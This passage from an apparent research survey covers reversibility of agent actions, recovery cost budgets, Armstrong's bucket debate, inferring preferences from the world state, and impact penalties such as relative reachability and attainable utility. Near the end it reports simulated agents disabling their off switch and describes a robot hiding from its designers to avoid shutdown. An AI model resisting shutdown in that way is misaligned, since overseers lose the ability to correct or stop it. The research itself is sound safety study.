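Requiring certainty that an action can be undone also makes checking harder. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, as it is for deterministic actions. Deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so any method must take exponential time in the worst case. If a single policy has to cover all the starting states, the problem is at least that hard, but its exact difficulty is unknown.

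Strong reversibility sets no limit on how long recovery will take. Med and colleagues point out that tossing a coin is strongly reversible. If a fair coin showed heads before the toss and lands on tails, the agent can keep tossing until it shows heads again. This takes two more tosses on average, but no number of tosses is certain to be enough.

### What it costs to go back

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add costs to these definitions. Every action in their model has a positive cost. Let Π<sub>s</sub> be a recovery policy, which aims to return to the starting state s, and let s′ be a possible outcome of the original action. Then best<sub>s</sub>(Π<sub>s</sub>, s′) is the lowest total cost of any route from s′ back to s that could occur under the policy, and worst<sub>s</sub>(Π<sub>s</sub>, s′) is the highest. If the agent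 could go round a loop while following the policy, the worst cost has no limit, because each repetition adds to the total.

The costs for the action as a whole are

best-case reversal cost = max over s and s′ of best<sub>s</sub>(Π<sub>s</sub>, s′)

worst-case reversal cost = max over s and s′ of worst<sub>s</sub>(Π<sub>s</sub>, s′).

Both formulas take the maximum over every starting state under consideration and every outcome of the original action. "Best case" therefore means only that the recovery goes well, even if the action had the outcome that is hardest to undo.

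An action is weakly reversible within a budget k if some recovery policy has a best-case cost of at most k. It is strongly reversible within k if some policy that is sure to succeed has a worst-case cost of at most k. Every action that is strongly reversible within k is also weakly reversible within k, but a weakly reversible action may not be strongly reversible within the same budget.

Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that shops online. It can search for an item, add it to a cart, remove it, place an order, cancel an order that has not shipped, and return one that has. Returning an item has a cost of 10, and each other action has a cost of 1. Adding an item can fail if the item becomes unavailable first, and the agent then has to search again.

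| Action | Possible outcome | Route back to the earlier state | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | The item is in the cart | Remove | 1 | 1 |
| Add to cart | The item has become unavailable | Search | 1 | 1 |
| Place order | The order has not shipped | Cancel, search, add | 3 | No limit |
| Place order | The order has shipped | Return, search, add | 12 | No limit |

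Adding an item is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, since the agent can return to the item's page in one step whichever outcome occurs. Placing an order is weakly reversible only within a budget of 12 or more, because the budget has to cover the case where the order has already shipped.

The cost of reversing the order has no worst-case limit because restoring the earlier state requires the agent to put the item back in the cart, which can fail. Each failure adds 2 to the total, for a new search and a new attempt, so n failures bring it to 12 + 2n. Under the fairness assumption the agent will eventually succeed, which makes the order strongly reversible, but no finite budget is certain to be enough.

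The cost of undoing an action can have no upper limit without being high on average. If each attempt to add the item succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of undoing a shipped order is 10 + 2/p. This is 14 if half the attempts succeed and 210 if one in a hundred does. Canonaco and colleagues leave out expected costs because standard models of this kind list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Their worst-case measure is therefore the same for a slightly unreliable shop and a very unreliable one.

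They suggest that an agent could act on its own when an action has a small strong budget, and ask a person when the action has no acceptable strong budget. A small weak budget would not be enough, since it shows only that recovery within that budget is possible. Like Garfinkel's direct cost, these budgets leave out any harm that occurs before the agent recovers.

### Results on planning benchmarks

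Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems, such as moving blocks and operating lifts, that Med and colleagues had used. They looked for recovery policies that work from every starting state and use only the variables in each action's preconditions.

| Result | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Recovery certain, at a limited cost | 383 |
| Recovery certain eventually, but with no limit on cost | 506 |
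| Recovery possible, but not shown to be certain | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| No answer | 813 |

The tests were inconclusive for 43 percent of the actions, partly because the criterion is so demanding. For 693 of the 1,871 actions, no single policy could guarantee recovery from every starting state, because the action overwrites a variable without checking its value first. Some of those actions may still be reversible from the particular state an agent is in.

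Of the 506 actions with no limit on recovery cost, 504 came from a single problem about air travel. Med and colleagues had already classified these as strongly reversible. Both classifications can be right, because an agent may be certain to recover eventually even if the cost of recovery has no upper limit. A broader search might also find policies that avoid the loops, or that recover from the other actions at lower cost, so the finite budgets are only upper limits on the true cost of recovery.

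When every action counted as 1 toward the budget, the median strong budget, for certain recovery, was 1, and the median weak budget, for possible recovery, was 5. These medians don't show that certain recovery needs a smaller budget, because the strong median leaves out every action whose budget had no limit. The weak budgets were also high mainly because of the air-travel problem, whose actions had an average weak budget of about 7, compared with about 1 for the rest.

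The weak budget also depends on the costs that designers assign to actions. Assigning higher costs to actions that involve more variables raised the average weak budget from 4.5 to 17.2, although every action stayed in the same category. A rule that let an agent act alone within a budget of 5 would therefore allow very different actions under the two sets of costs, so designers need to set the costs before they choose the limit.

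On a laptop, searching for a possible recovery took about 0.05 seconds per action on average, and searching for a certain one took about four seconds. Canonaco and colleagues also devised a quick test that can rule out recovery within a given budget. When each action used 1 unit of the budget, the test ruled out recovery for 788 of 1,178 eligible actions at a budget of 1, but for only 64 at a budget of 10. These problems were small and had complete models, so the timings are little help in estimating how long it would take to check an office network.

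### Budgets for several steps

Canonaco and colleagues prove that when designers build an action's recovery policy from separate pieces, each covering different starting states, the budget for the whole is no more than the largest budget among the pieces. This is because the agent started from only one state and needs only one recovery. For weak reversal, combining the pieces can lower the budget further, since one piece may contain a shortcut for another.

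For strong reversal, their proof also requires that no two pieces specify an action for the same state. As Med and colleagues explain, a policy chooses the next action from the current state alone. If recoveries aimed at two different starting states pass through the same state, that state doesn't determine which starting state to return to. When the pieces don't overlap, the overall worst-case cost is exactly the largest worst-case cost of any piece, and it is unbounded if any piece's cost is unbounded.

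An agent that takes a series of different actions may have to undo all of them. If it undoes them in reverse order, the total cost is at most the sum of their budgets. An agent allowed to take any action with a budget of up to 5 could therefore accumulate a recovery cost of 500 in a hundred steps without breaking its rule. Designers who want to limit the total need to set a budget for the whole series.

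The sum of the separate budgets can also be far higher than recovery requires. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, describe an agent that throws and carries the same block between several places in four moves. It doesn't need to retrace them, because carrying the block straight back restores the earlier state, and checking the series as a whole can reveal this shorter recovery.

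### The probability of getting back

Models in reinforcement learning usually include probabilities, so researchers can ask how likely an agent is to return. Many earlier methods let an agent explore freely on the assumption that it could always get from any state to any other, but a real robot may fall into a hole or break. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead restrict the agent to exploring in ways that leave it able to return with at least a chosen probability, given what it believes about its surroundings. They showed that finding the best such policy is computationally hard in general, so their method searches a smaller set of policies that are guaranteed to meet the requirement.

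For a single action a in a known environment, the probability of return from state s is

return probability = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′, s),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each outcome, and R(s′, s) is the probability of getting back from it to s under the best policy. In a model with finitely many states, an action is strongly reversible if R is 1 for every outcome, and weakly reversible if R is above 0 for every outcome.

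The formula averages over outcomes, so an action can count as reversible under it but irreversible under the planning definitions. Suppose closing the window in a draught breaks it one time in ten, and otherwise the person can always reopen it. The return probability is 0.9, so the action counts as reversible if the designer requires 0.8. Under the planning definitions it is irreversible, because one of its outcomes can't be undone. These stricter definitions are safer when the bad outcome would be a catastrophe, but the average is more useful when the risk is tolerable, as it may be with a broken window.

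A limit on each action also gives little protection over a long run. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being reversible, the chance that it can undo all of them is only about 37 percent. A designer who wants the agent to be able to return to its starting point should set the requirement for the whole run.

Reversibility can also be measured as the probability of undoing an action within a given budget. If half of the shopping agent's attempts to add an item succeed, it has a 50 percent chance of undoing a shipped order within a budget of 12, an 88 percent chance within 16 and a 97 percent chance within 20. A user learns more from these figures than from either the best-case cost of 12 or the absence of a worst-case limit, but calculating them requires knowing how often the attempts succeed.

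### What the definitions take for granted

All these definitions apply to a model, so their results hold in the world only if the model is right. If the shop discontinues an item, adding it to the cart will never succeed again, and the recovery that was guaranteed in the model becomes impossible. Small details of the model can also matter. Canonaco and colleagues found that Med and colleagues' software had discarded outcomes in which an action changes nothing. They restored these outcomes because a failed attempt that changes nothing may keep a recovery looping.

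The definitions also need a fixed list of states. If the shopping model has no variable for the user's bank balance, returning the item and putting it back in the cart restores the earlier state, even if the user has paid for postage twice. Adding the balance would make the same order irreversible unless the agent could recover the money. The definitions leave it to whoever builds the model to decide which differences should count.

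Finally, whether an action counts as irreversible depends on which recovery actions the model includes. Breaking the window is irreversible only because the model has no glazier to replace it. Adding one would make the breakage reversible without changing anything about the window, so a proof of irreversibility holds only for the recovery actions listed.

Software designers face the same problem when they sort an agent's tools by whether the agent can undo their effects, as Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) do in *Revisable by Design*. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a hand-written list of remedies to search for a way to undo an agent's action before allowing it. They call the sequence it finds a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". If the list omits a remedy that works, the system may block a harmless action, and if it includes one that fails, the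 system may allow an action that nobody can undo.

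## Which differences have to be undone?

Every action changes something that nobody can restore, so a usable definition of reversibility has to ignore some differences. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) uses the example of a bucket of water to argue that choosing which differences to ignore requires some knowledge of what people want. Measuring lost options requires the same choice, because an agent has to know which outcomes to treat as different before it can count the ones it can reach.

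### The bucket and the pool

A robot has to reach a destination, and the fastest route runs through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and a robot taking this route would kick it into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool.

Armstrong describes three kinds of water the bucket might hold. If it is ordinary water, people care only about roughly how much there is, and the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket in the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the water for an industrial process, people care about the balance of salts, which takes a lot of difficult work to restore. If the water is from the last bath a much-loved husband took before he died, people care about the exact molecules, which nobody can restore.

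The kick is physically the same each time, and so are the means of recovery. Only the list of things to restore is different.

Having the robot walk round the bucket whatever is in it would work here, but Armstrong argues that such caution fails as a general policy. Almost every action does large and irreversible damage to some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain. Depending on the circumstances, the kick may be forbidden, allowed or required, and Armstrong thinks that only human preferences distinguish these cases. He concludes that any measure of irreversibility or low impact must include some information about those preferences.

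### Can a measure do without preferences?

Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, replied under the post that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. Turner's method penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals (its attainable utility), and he said that literal reversibility matters little to it. In his view, the important thing is that the agent doesn't take power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. He expected his agent to walk round the bucket, since kicking it would affect the agent's ability to pursue most of those goals.

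Armstrong answered that a random set of goals might or might not include some that depend on the salts or the molecules, so the agent could protect a worthless bucket or kick a precious one. Turner's reply is stronger if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because people who lose a bucket of water but keep control of the robot can tell it to be more careful next time. That does not help the widower, whose loss is permanent even though the robot has taken no power from anyone.

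Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, thought the discussion of molecules was a distraction. She summarized Armstrong's objection as the claim that a measure with no information about human values must penalize kicking the bucket equally whether or not the water is precious to someone. Armstrong and Turner accepted this summary, although Turner said a deeper disagreement remained about what such a measure needs to achieve.

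Krakovna suggested that the missing information could go into two kinds of weights. The first is the weight of the penalty relative to the reward for the task. If the robot is going to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, its designers can set this weight low so that it will kick the bucket of water. The second is the weight on each state or goal within the penalty, which can reflect how much the water matters. She thought an agent could infer some of these weights from the situation it starts in. On this view, a measure of impact can depend on human values as long as it needs less information about them than a system that has to learn everything people want.

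Armstrong also thinks a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree about what counts as a small impact. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a useful measure with no human values in it was probably impossible, a point she credited to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. She was not sure that learning a limited set of preferences would be easier than learning preferences in general. A separate penalty for impact might still make the agent's whole reward easier for people to interpret.

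Two other replies are attempts to get the right answer without asking anyone what they value. Michael Cohen pointed out that, for most goals, one bucket of correctly balanced water is as good as another, so spilling it sets those goals back by roughly the effort and materials needed to mix more. A mixture would get more protection the harder it was to replace and the more uses it had. Cohen was very unsure whether Turner's method would work this way in practice. Even if it did, it would protect the factory's water but not the bathwater, which is easy to replace for almost every goal except the widower's.

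Donald Hobson proposed judging a difference by its later consequences. A small change in the salts in the bucket matters a great deal if someone is about to pour it into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, but not if someone is about to tip it into the pool anyway. Hobson imagined giving a robot an hour to act and another hour to reverse what it did. The test would then compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, using only the kinds of facts that help predict the future, such as the level of radiation in the air but not the exact position of a speck of dust.

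This rule handles some awkward cases well. It would let a robot shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if a great deal later depended on their order, because the robot couldn't predict the effect, but it would not let the robot twitch its elbow in a way it knew would cause a hurricane. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, similarly asked Krakovna what separates a butterfly whose wingbeat happens to change the weather a year later from an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city, other than that people care about one and not the other. Hobson's answer would be that only the agent steering the hurricane moves a large amount of energy in a direction it can predict.

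Armstrong replied that physical measures of this kind don't match people's ideas of what is similar enough. Someone who just needs some liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, but the widower won't accept even an identical bucketful. Hobson called his proposal a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing like it worked.

Cost and consequences therefore help distinguish the ordinary bucket from the industrial one, and an agent may be able to estimate both without learning anyone's preferences. The bathwater, however, matters only because the widower is attached to it. A detailed enough model of the world could include that attachment as a fact about him, but something would still have to justify giving it more weight in the measure than the position of a speck of dust. Researchers still disagree about how much information about preferences a measure needs,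 and whether it should protect things like the bathwater or only people's ability to stay in control.

### Reading preferences from the starting situation

Asking people about every bucket would take too long. Shah notes in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that existing methods need a lot of expensive human feedback to learn even simple tasks, and proposes using the state of the world as an extra source of information. Before a robot arrives in a home or workplace, the people there have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that somebody has been taking care not to break it.

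Suppose Alice crosses a room once a day by either of two equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a route at random, and the chance that it survives ten days is 1 in 1,024. If she does care, it is certain to survive. A robot that finds the vase intact after ten days therefore has strong evidence that she cares. But if neither route goes near the vase, it will survive either way, and the robot can't infer from it whether she cares.

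Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It describes Alice's preferences by a list of weights θ on features of the world, such as the number of broken vases. It then looks for the weights that make the present state s<sub>0</sub> most likely:

p(s<sub>0</sub> | θ) = Σ p(past, s<sub>0</sub> | θ),

where the sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to s<sub>0</sub>. The model assumes that Alice usually chooses better actions over worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot adds the inferred preferences to the reward that its designers specified, and acts on the combination.

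In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that used relative reachability. That method penalises an agent for making states unreachable that would have been reachable if it had done nothing.

| Situation | Robot using relative reachability | Robot inferring preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the shortest path | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A fragile toy train runs round a track | Avoids it | Avoids it |
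| A basket near some trees holds two apples, and the robot has no stated task | Does nothing useful | Picks more apples |
| A train needs a new battery, but the stated task does not mention it | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
| A vase stands where Alice never had reason to walk | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The battery test is closest to the case in which Armstrong's robot should kick the bucket. Nobody replaces used batteries in this world, so using one is irreversible, and relative reachability penalizes doing so. The other robot saw that one of the two original batteries was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also made the mistake, harmless in this case, of inferring that she disliked batteries, because that would have explained the missing one almost as well.

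The vase in the last row was as fragile as the first, but the robot could learn nothing about it from Alice's route. The robot was given her starting point, and no sensible path from there to her goal went near the vase. The robot behaved more safely when Shah and colleagues withheld her starting point and had it consider every place she might have started. Some of the possible routes then passed the vase, so the robot avoided it.

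The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a history, it learns little. In the example with two routes, the vase is only twice as likely to be intact after one day of walking if she cares about it as if she doesn't. If the robot assumes too long a history, it still tends to learn what to avoid, but it can misjudge what to do. For example, if it assumes that Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it infers that she doesn't much want apples.

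To use this method on the bucket, the robot would need some sign that people had gone out of their way to protect it. The robot could infer that the bucket mattered if swimmers had walked round it for years, but if the widower had put it there that morning, it would look like any other bucket. The method may help to set the weight of each feature, but somebody still has to choose a suitable list of features. Shah and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and also told the robot how its world worked. If a list had no entry for salts, the robot could never infer that anyone cared about them.

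Some things that people value are not the result of their efforts. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent using the method to interfere with other people's actions, as in the sushi example, because the method treats the starting state as a standard. The toy train didn't show this problem, since the robot gave no weight to the train's position and let it keep moving. Unlike the train, which can return to an earlier position, the sushi can't be restored once someone eats it.

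### How the description changes the number

The choice of description matters even more for measuring lost options. In the folder example, deleting the original made two of the five states unreachable, a loss of 40 percent. The simplest form of relative reachability gives the same figure because it averages the loss over all states, weighting them equally.

Now suppose the model counts ten formats of the reformatted summary as separate states instead of one. There are then 14 states, and deleting the original still loses two, so the loss falls to about 14 percent even though the files, the agent and the user haven't changed. Other descriptions of the same folder give very different results.

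| What the model distinguishes | States | Lost when the agent deletes the original | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original states | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Ten formats for the reformatted summary | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Ten sets of notes that could go with the original | 23 | 20 | 87% |
| Only whether the folder holds a readable document | 2 | 0 | 0% |

This problem matters even when designers only compare actions within one model, because the model's description can change which action comes out worse. Suppose an agent must delete either a report or a photograph to free space, and it prefers the action that loses fewer possible states. If the model distinguishes ten layouts of the report and only one version of the photograph, there are 22 possible states, counting those in which either file or both are gone. Deleting the report loses 20 of them and deleting the photograph loses 11, so the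 agent deletes the photograph. If the model instead distinguishes ten ways of cropping the photograph and one layout of the report, the same rule makes the agent delete the report.

People value access to some states much more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. This can solve the problem of the ten formats. If the reformatted summary has a weight of one fifth and its formats share that weight equally, each has a weight of one fiftieth, and deleting the original is a 40 percent loss again. But to split the weight this way, the designer has to know that the ten formats are versions of one thing and judge that their differences don't matter much. If the user urgently needs the original, the weights should change, and the loss could be close to 100 percent.

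The choice of description matters less in one respect when a method measures progress towards goals instead of counting states. In the discussion of the bucket, Krakovna accepted that the result can stay the same under different descriptions if each is detailed enough to express what people want. But a designer who doesn't know what people want can't check whether a description is detailed enough. A model that records only the volume of water in the bucket can't express what the widower wants, however many goals the designer defines in terms of volume.

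### Counting options as a measure of freedom

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much freedom of choice a person has. The obvious method is to count the options on the person's menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that this crude method follows from three assumptions that each seem reasonable:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
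- Adding a second option to a menu of one increases freedom.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change which offers more freedom.

The proof starts from the first assumption, under which a menu with only the original file offers as much freedom as a menu with only the summary. By the third, the two menus still tie if a photograph is added to each. Swapping one option at a time can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size must tie. The second assumption makes two options better than one, and the third extends this to larger menus. Menus can therefore be ranked only by their number of options, a rule Pattanaik and Xu themselves call a "naive principle".

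Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the first assumption. He weakened the second so that an extra option might leave freedom unchanged, and the third so that it covered only adding options. The possible rankings were then counting the options, counting them up to some limit, and treating all menus as equal. None of these depends on what the options are. Foster argues that counting is all that is left when nobody can tell the options apart, and that it is hard to defend once information about their quality is available.

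One objection is that near-identical options should not count separately. A user offered the same summary in ten fonts has less choice than a user offered ten different documents. Foster cites a proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to measure how much the options differ in their characteristics instead of how many there are. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) argues that a menu with infinitely many options may offer less freedom than one with three, and proposes measuring the options' diversity and value together.

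Measuring diversity works well for the ten formats. If the designer groups them as one kind of outcome, deleting the original eliminates two of the five kinds, as before. It works less well for the bucket, because bathwater and tap water are nearly identical by almost any physical measure. To treat them as different, the designer would have to base the measure of similarity on what the widower cares about.

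Another objection is that worthless options should not count at all. In an example that Foster adapts from the economist Amartya Sen, one menu has three options that everyone considers "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three that everyone considers "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Counting options ranks the menus equally. Economists usually judge a menu by its best option, which gives the right answer here but implies that the other options have no value. If the user's favourite outcome is a neatly formatted summary, deleting the original is no loss by this standard.

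That is reasonable only if the user's preferences are known and will not change. Under Foster's own approach, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. He imagines a film fan, Kamala, who on some nights wants as many dance scenes as possible and on others as many fight scenes. Two films at opposite extremes give her more freedom than two in between, because the first pair contains her favourite whatever her mood. Variety matters here only because she doesn't yet know what she will want.

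The result of Foster's rule depends on how many preferences are allowed. With one, the rule compares only the best option on each menu. With every logically possible preference, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains everything on the other menu. The rule then can't rank the choices of an agent that has to delete either the report or the photograph, because each choice keeps something the other loses. This is close to Armstrong's reason for rejecting a rule that protects every possible goal.

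The economist Kenneth Arrow's approach, which Foster also describes, avoids this by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best available option across those preferences. Suppose the user has a 70 percent chance of wanting the original and a 30 percent chance of wanting a reformatted summary. Deleting the original then reduces their chance of getting what they want from 100 percent to 30 percent. Dividing the summary into ten formats makes no difference, as long as the chances of wanting each one still add up to 30 percent.

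Foster notes that Arrow's method can reduce to simple counting if every possible preference is equally likely. In the folder example, if the user is equally likely to want each of the five states, deleting the original has a 40 percent chance of disappointing them. The chance falls to about 14 percent if they are equally likely to want each of the 14 states. A designer who counts states is therefore assuming something about what the user wants, and that assumption changes each time someone divides a state in two.

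## How can the loss of options be turned into a number?

An agent can take lost options into account only if its designers express them as a number that it can weigh against its reward. Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state the agent has produced, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is a weight the designers choose. If β is 0, the agent ignores everything outside its task. If β is very large, the agent avoids whatever d penalises, however valuable the task. With a weight in between, it can walk around the vase and still break eggs for an omelette.

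Proposals differ mainly in how they define d. The five-state folder makes them easy to compare. The baseline is staying in A, where the original and the working copy are both in place. The agent can archive the working copy (B), delete the original and leave a summary (C), or wipe the folder (E).

### How hard it is to get back

The simplest measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

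R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ<sup>N</sup>],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If the agent never arrives, γ<sup>N</sup> counts as 0. *Unreachability* is then 1 − R(s; s′). Without a discount (γ equal to 1), it is the probability that the agent fails to get back even under the best policy.

Archiving the working copy is reversible, so its unreachability is 0. Deleting the original and wiping the folder both have the maximum unreachability of 1, so the measure doesn't reflect how much is lost. If an agent is going to delete the original anyway, wiping the rest of the folder adds no penalty, just as breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. A larger β doesn't help, because it raises both penalties equally. In the box puzzle, where neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, an agent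 with this penalty took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

### What share of states is lost

Relative reachability takes account of every state the agent could have reached, as well as the one it left:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum covers all n states x, and any increase in reachability counts as 0. Without a discount, deleting the original scores 0.4, the same 40 percent loss as before, while archiving scores 0 and wiping the folder scores 4/5 = 0.8.

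With a discount, reversible actions also incur a penalty. Suppose γ is 0.9. From A, reachability is 1 for A, 0.9 for B, C and E, and 0.81 for D, which is two steps away. From B, it is 0.9 for A, 0.81 for C and E, and 0.729 for D. Archiving therefore lowers reachability by 0.1 for A, 0.09 each for C and E, and 0.081 for D. These losses add up to 0.361, and dividing by five gives a penalty of about 0.07.

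| Measure | Archive the copy (B) | Delete the original (C) | Wipe the folder (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, no discount | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, no discount | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

A discount is useful when returning is possible but slow. If an agent buried the working copy so deep in an archive that retrieving it took 30 steps, the undiscounted measure would still give a penalty of 0. But the discount reflects only time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a state one step away counts as close even if that step is very costly. An agent that could recover the original only by paying a large ransom would receive almost as small a penalty as one that had never lost it.

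The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each further loss can add less than the one before. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which have four possible states between them. An agent that breaks one vase can still reach two of those states, so its penalty is 1/2. If it breaks the other as well, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 3/4. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states. By the same reasoning, with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 would add just under 0.5 in total.

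The exact measure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. The folder has 25 such pairs, but a system with a million states has a trillion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states. They also define a version for large systems that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, but this requires a definition of "similar".

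### What the agent could still achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Alongside the task, designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. It only has to keep track of how well it could pursue them. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the best score the agent could still get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

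penalty = Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

scale = Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where λ plays the role of β. The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss. Dividing by the scale prevents the penalty from growing just because the designers wrote the auxiliary scores in larger units.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals for the folder, and each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it, however long that takes.

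| Auxiliary goal | From A | From B | From C | From E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Have a readable summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Have an empty folder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty / scale, compared with staying in A | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the designers used five goals instead, one for being in each state, the last row would be 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the same as undiscounted relative reachability. Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility in which each goal is to reach one particular state. AUP needs a set of scores for each goal rather than for each state, so designers can keep the computation small by choosing few goals.

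The scale also gives λ a concrete meaning. If an action leaves the agent unable to score anything on any auxiliary goal, the penalty equals the scale, so the agent loses λ. In the small test worlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could do nothing afterward. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, so it never finished when λ was above 1.

### Why random goals can protect the right one

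AUP can protect the correct goal without anyone having to guess what it is. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every state of the folder a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle in any state it can reach. Its attainable utility for a goal is the highest score among those states. The highest-scoring state is A or B for two goals in five, and for those goals, deleting the original lowers the attainable score even though nobody wrote a goal about it. With five random goals, the chance that the deletion affects at least one is 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92 percent.

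The best of five random scores averages 5/6, the best of three averages 3/4, and a single score averages 1/2. With many random goals, the penalty divided by the scale is therefore about 0.1 for deleting the original and 0.4 for wiping the folder. Relative reachability gives 0.4 and 0.8 because it treats a lost state as a complete loss, even though an agent that loses its favourite state can usually fall back on one that is nearly as good. Designers who switch between the two measures need to choose the weight again.

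The protection fails when the thing that matters affects few states. Suppose an action in a system with 1,000 reachable states rules out only the one state the user needs. A random goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that state highest, and the average penalty is about one millionth. Adding more random goals makes this average more reliable but no larger.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hoped that preserving an agent's ability to achieve random goals would also preserve its ability to achieve the correct one. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested this by letting agents act for ten steps and then scoring how well they could do on each of 1,000 new random goals. In the box puzzle, an AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent on 78 percent of the goals. In a second small world, where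 the side effect was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better on only 49 percent, and the researchers weren't sure why. When the true goal included a penalty for the side effect itself, the AUP agent did far better in both worlds.

Designers can make the measure more likely to detect important lost options by choosing auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets before giving it a more ambitious task. The agent could then use that training to recognise actions that would make those jobs harder. This avoids listing every possible side effect, but the designers have to know roughly which jobs will matter.

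### Losses only, or every change?

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, while AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off. The factory robot that hides from its designers loses no options and gains many compared with letting them switch it off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

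In the folder example, suppose the user is about to switch the agent off while the folder is in state A, and the measure covers only the folder's contents. The agent can reach only A if it does nothing, but all five states if it blocks the switch. A measure that counts only losses gives blocking the switch a penalty of 0, while one that counts every change gives it 4/5 = 0.8, as much as wiping the folder. The second measure also penalises the agent by 0.8 for switching itself off when nobody was going to. Turner and colleagues want both penalties, because the agent should accept being switched off without seeking it.

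Tests by both teams in small simulated worlds fit this reasoning. Agents disabled the off switch when they were penalised only for losses relative to doing nothing. Penalising every change could prevent this, provided that the calculation extended far enough into the future to include the shutdown. Even then, an agent might resist being switched off, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty.

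Penalising every change also discourages improvements. Suppose the agent has deleted the original and then finds a backup. Restoring the file makes two more states reachable than leaving the folder in C, so the repair has a penalty of 0.4, the same as the original deletion. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an industrial system that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. People would want the system to use it, but a penalty on all impact discourages this.

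Theory gives a third answer. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli model an agent that starts out unsure of its goal and has a fixed probability p, at each step, of learning the true one. They prove that the agent does best if it maximises

average reward − [p / (1 − p)] × average loss of attainable utility,

where both averages cover all the goals that might turn out to be the true one. The formula also gives future rewards less weight when correction is likely to come soon. The loss in it can be negative, so gains on some goals cancel losses on others, and an agent that gains more than it loses receives a bonus.

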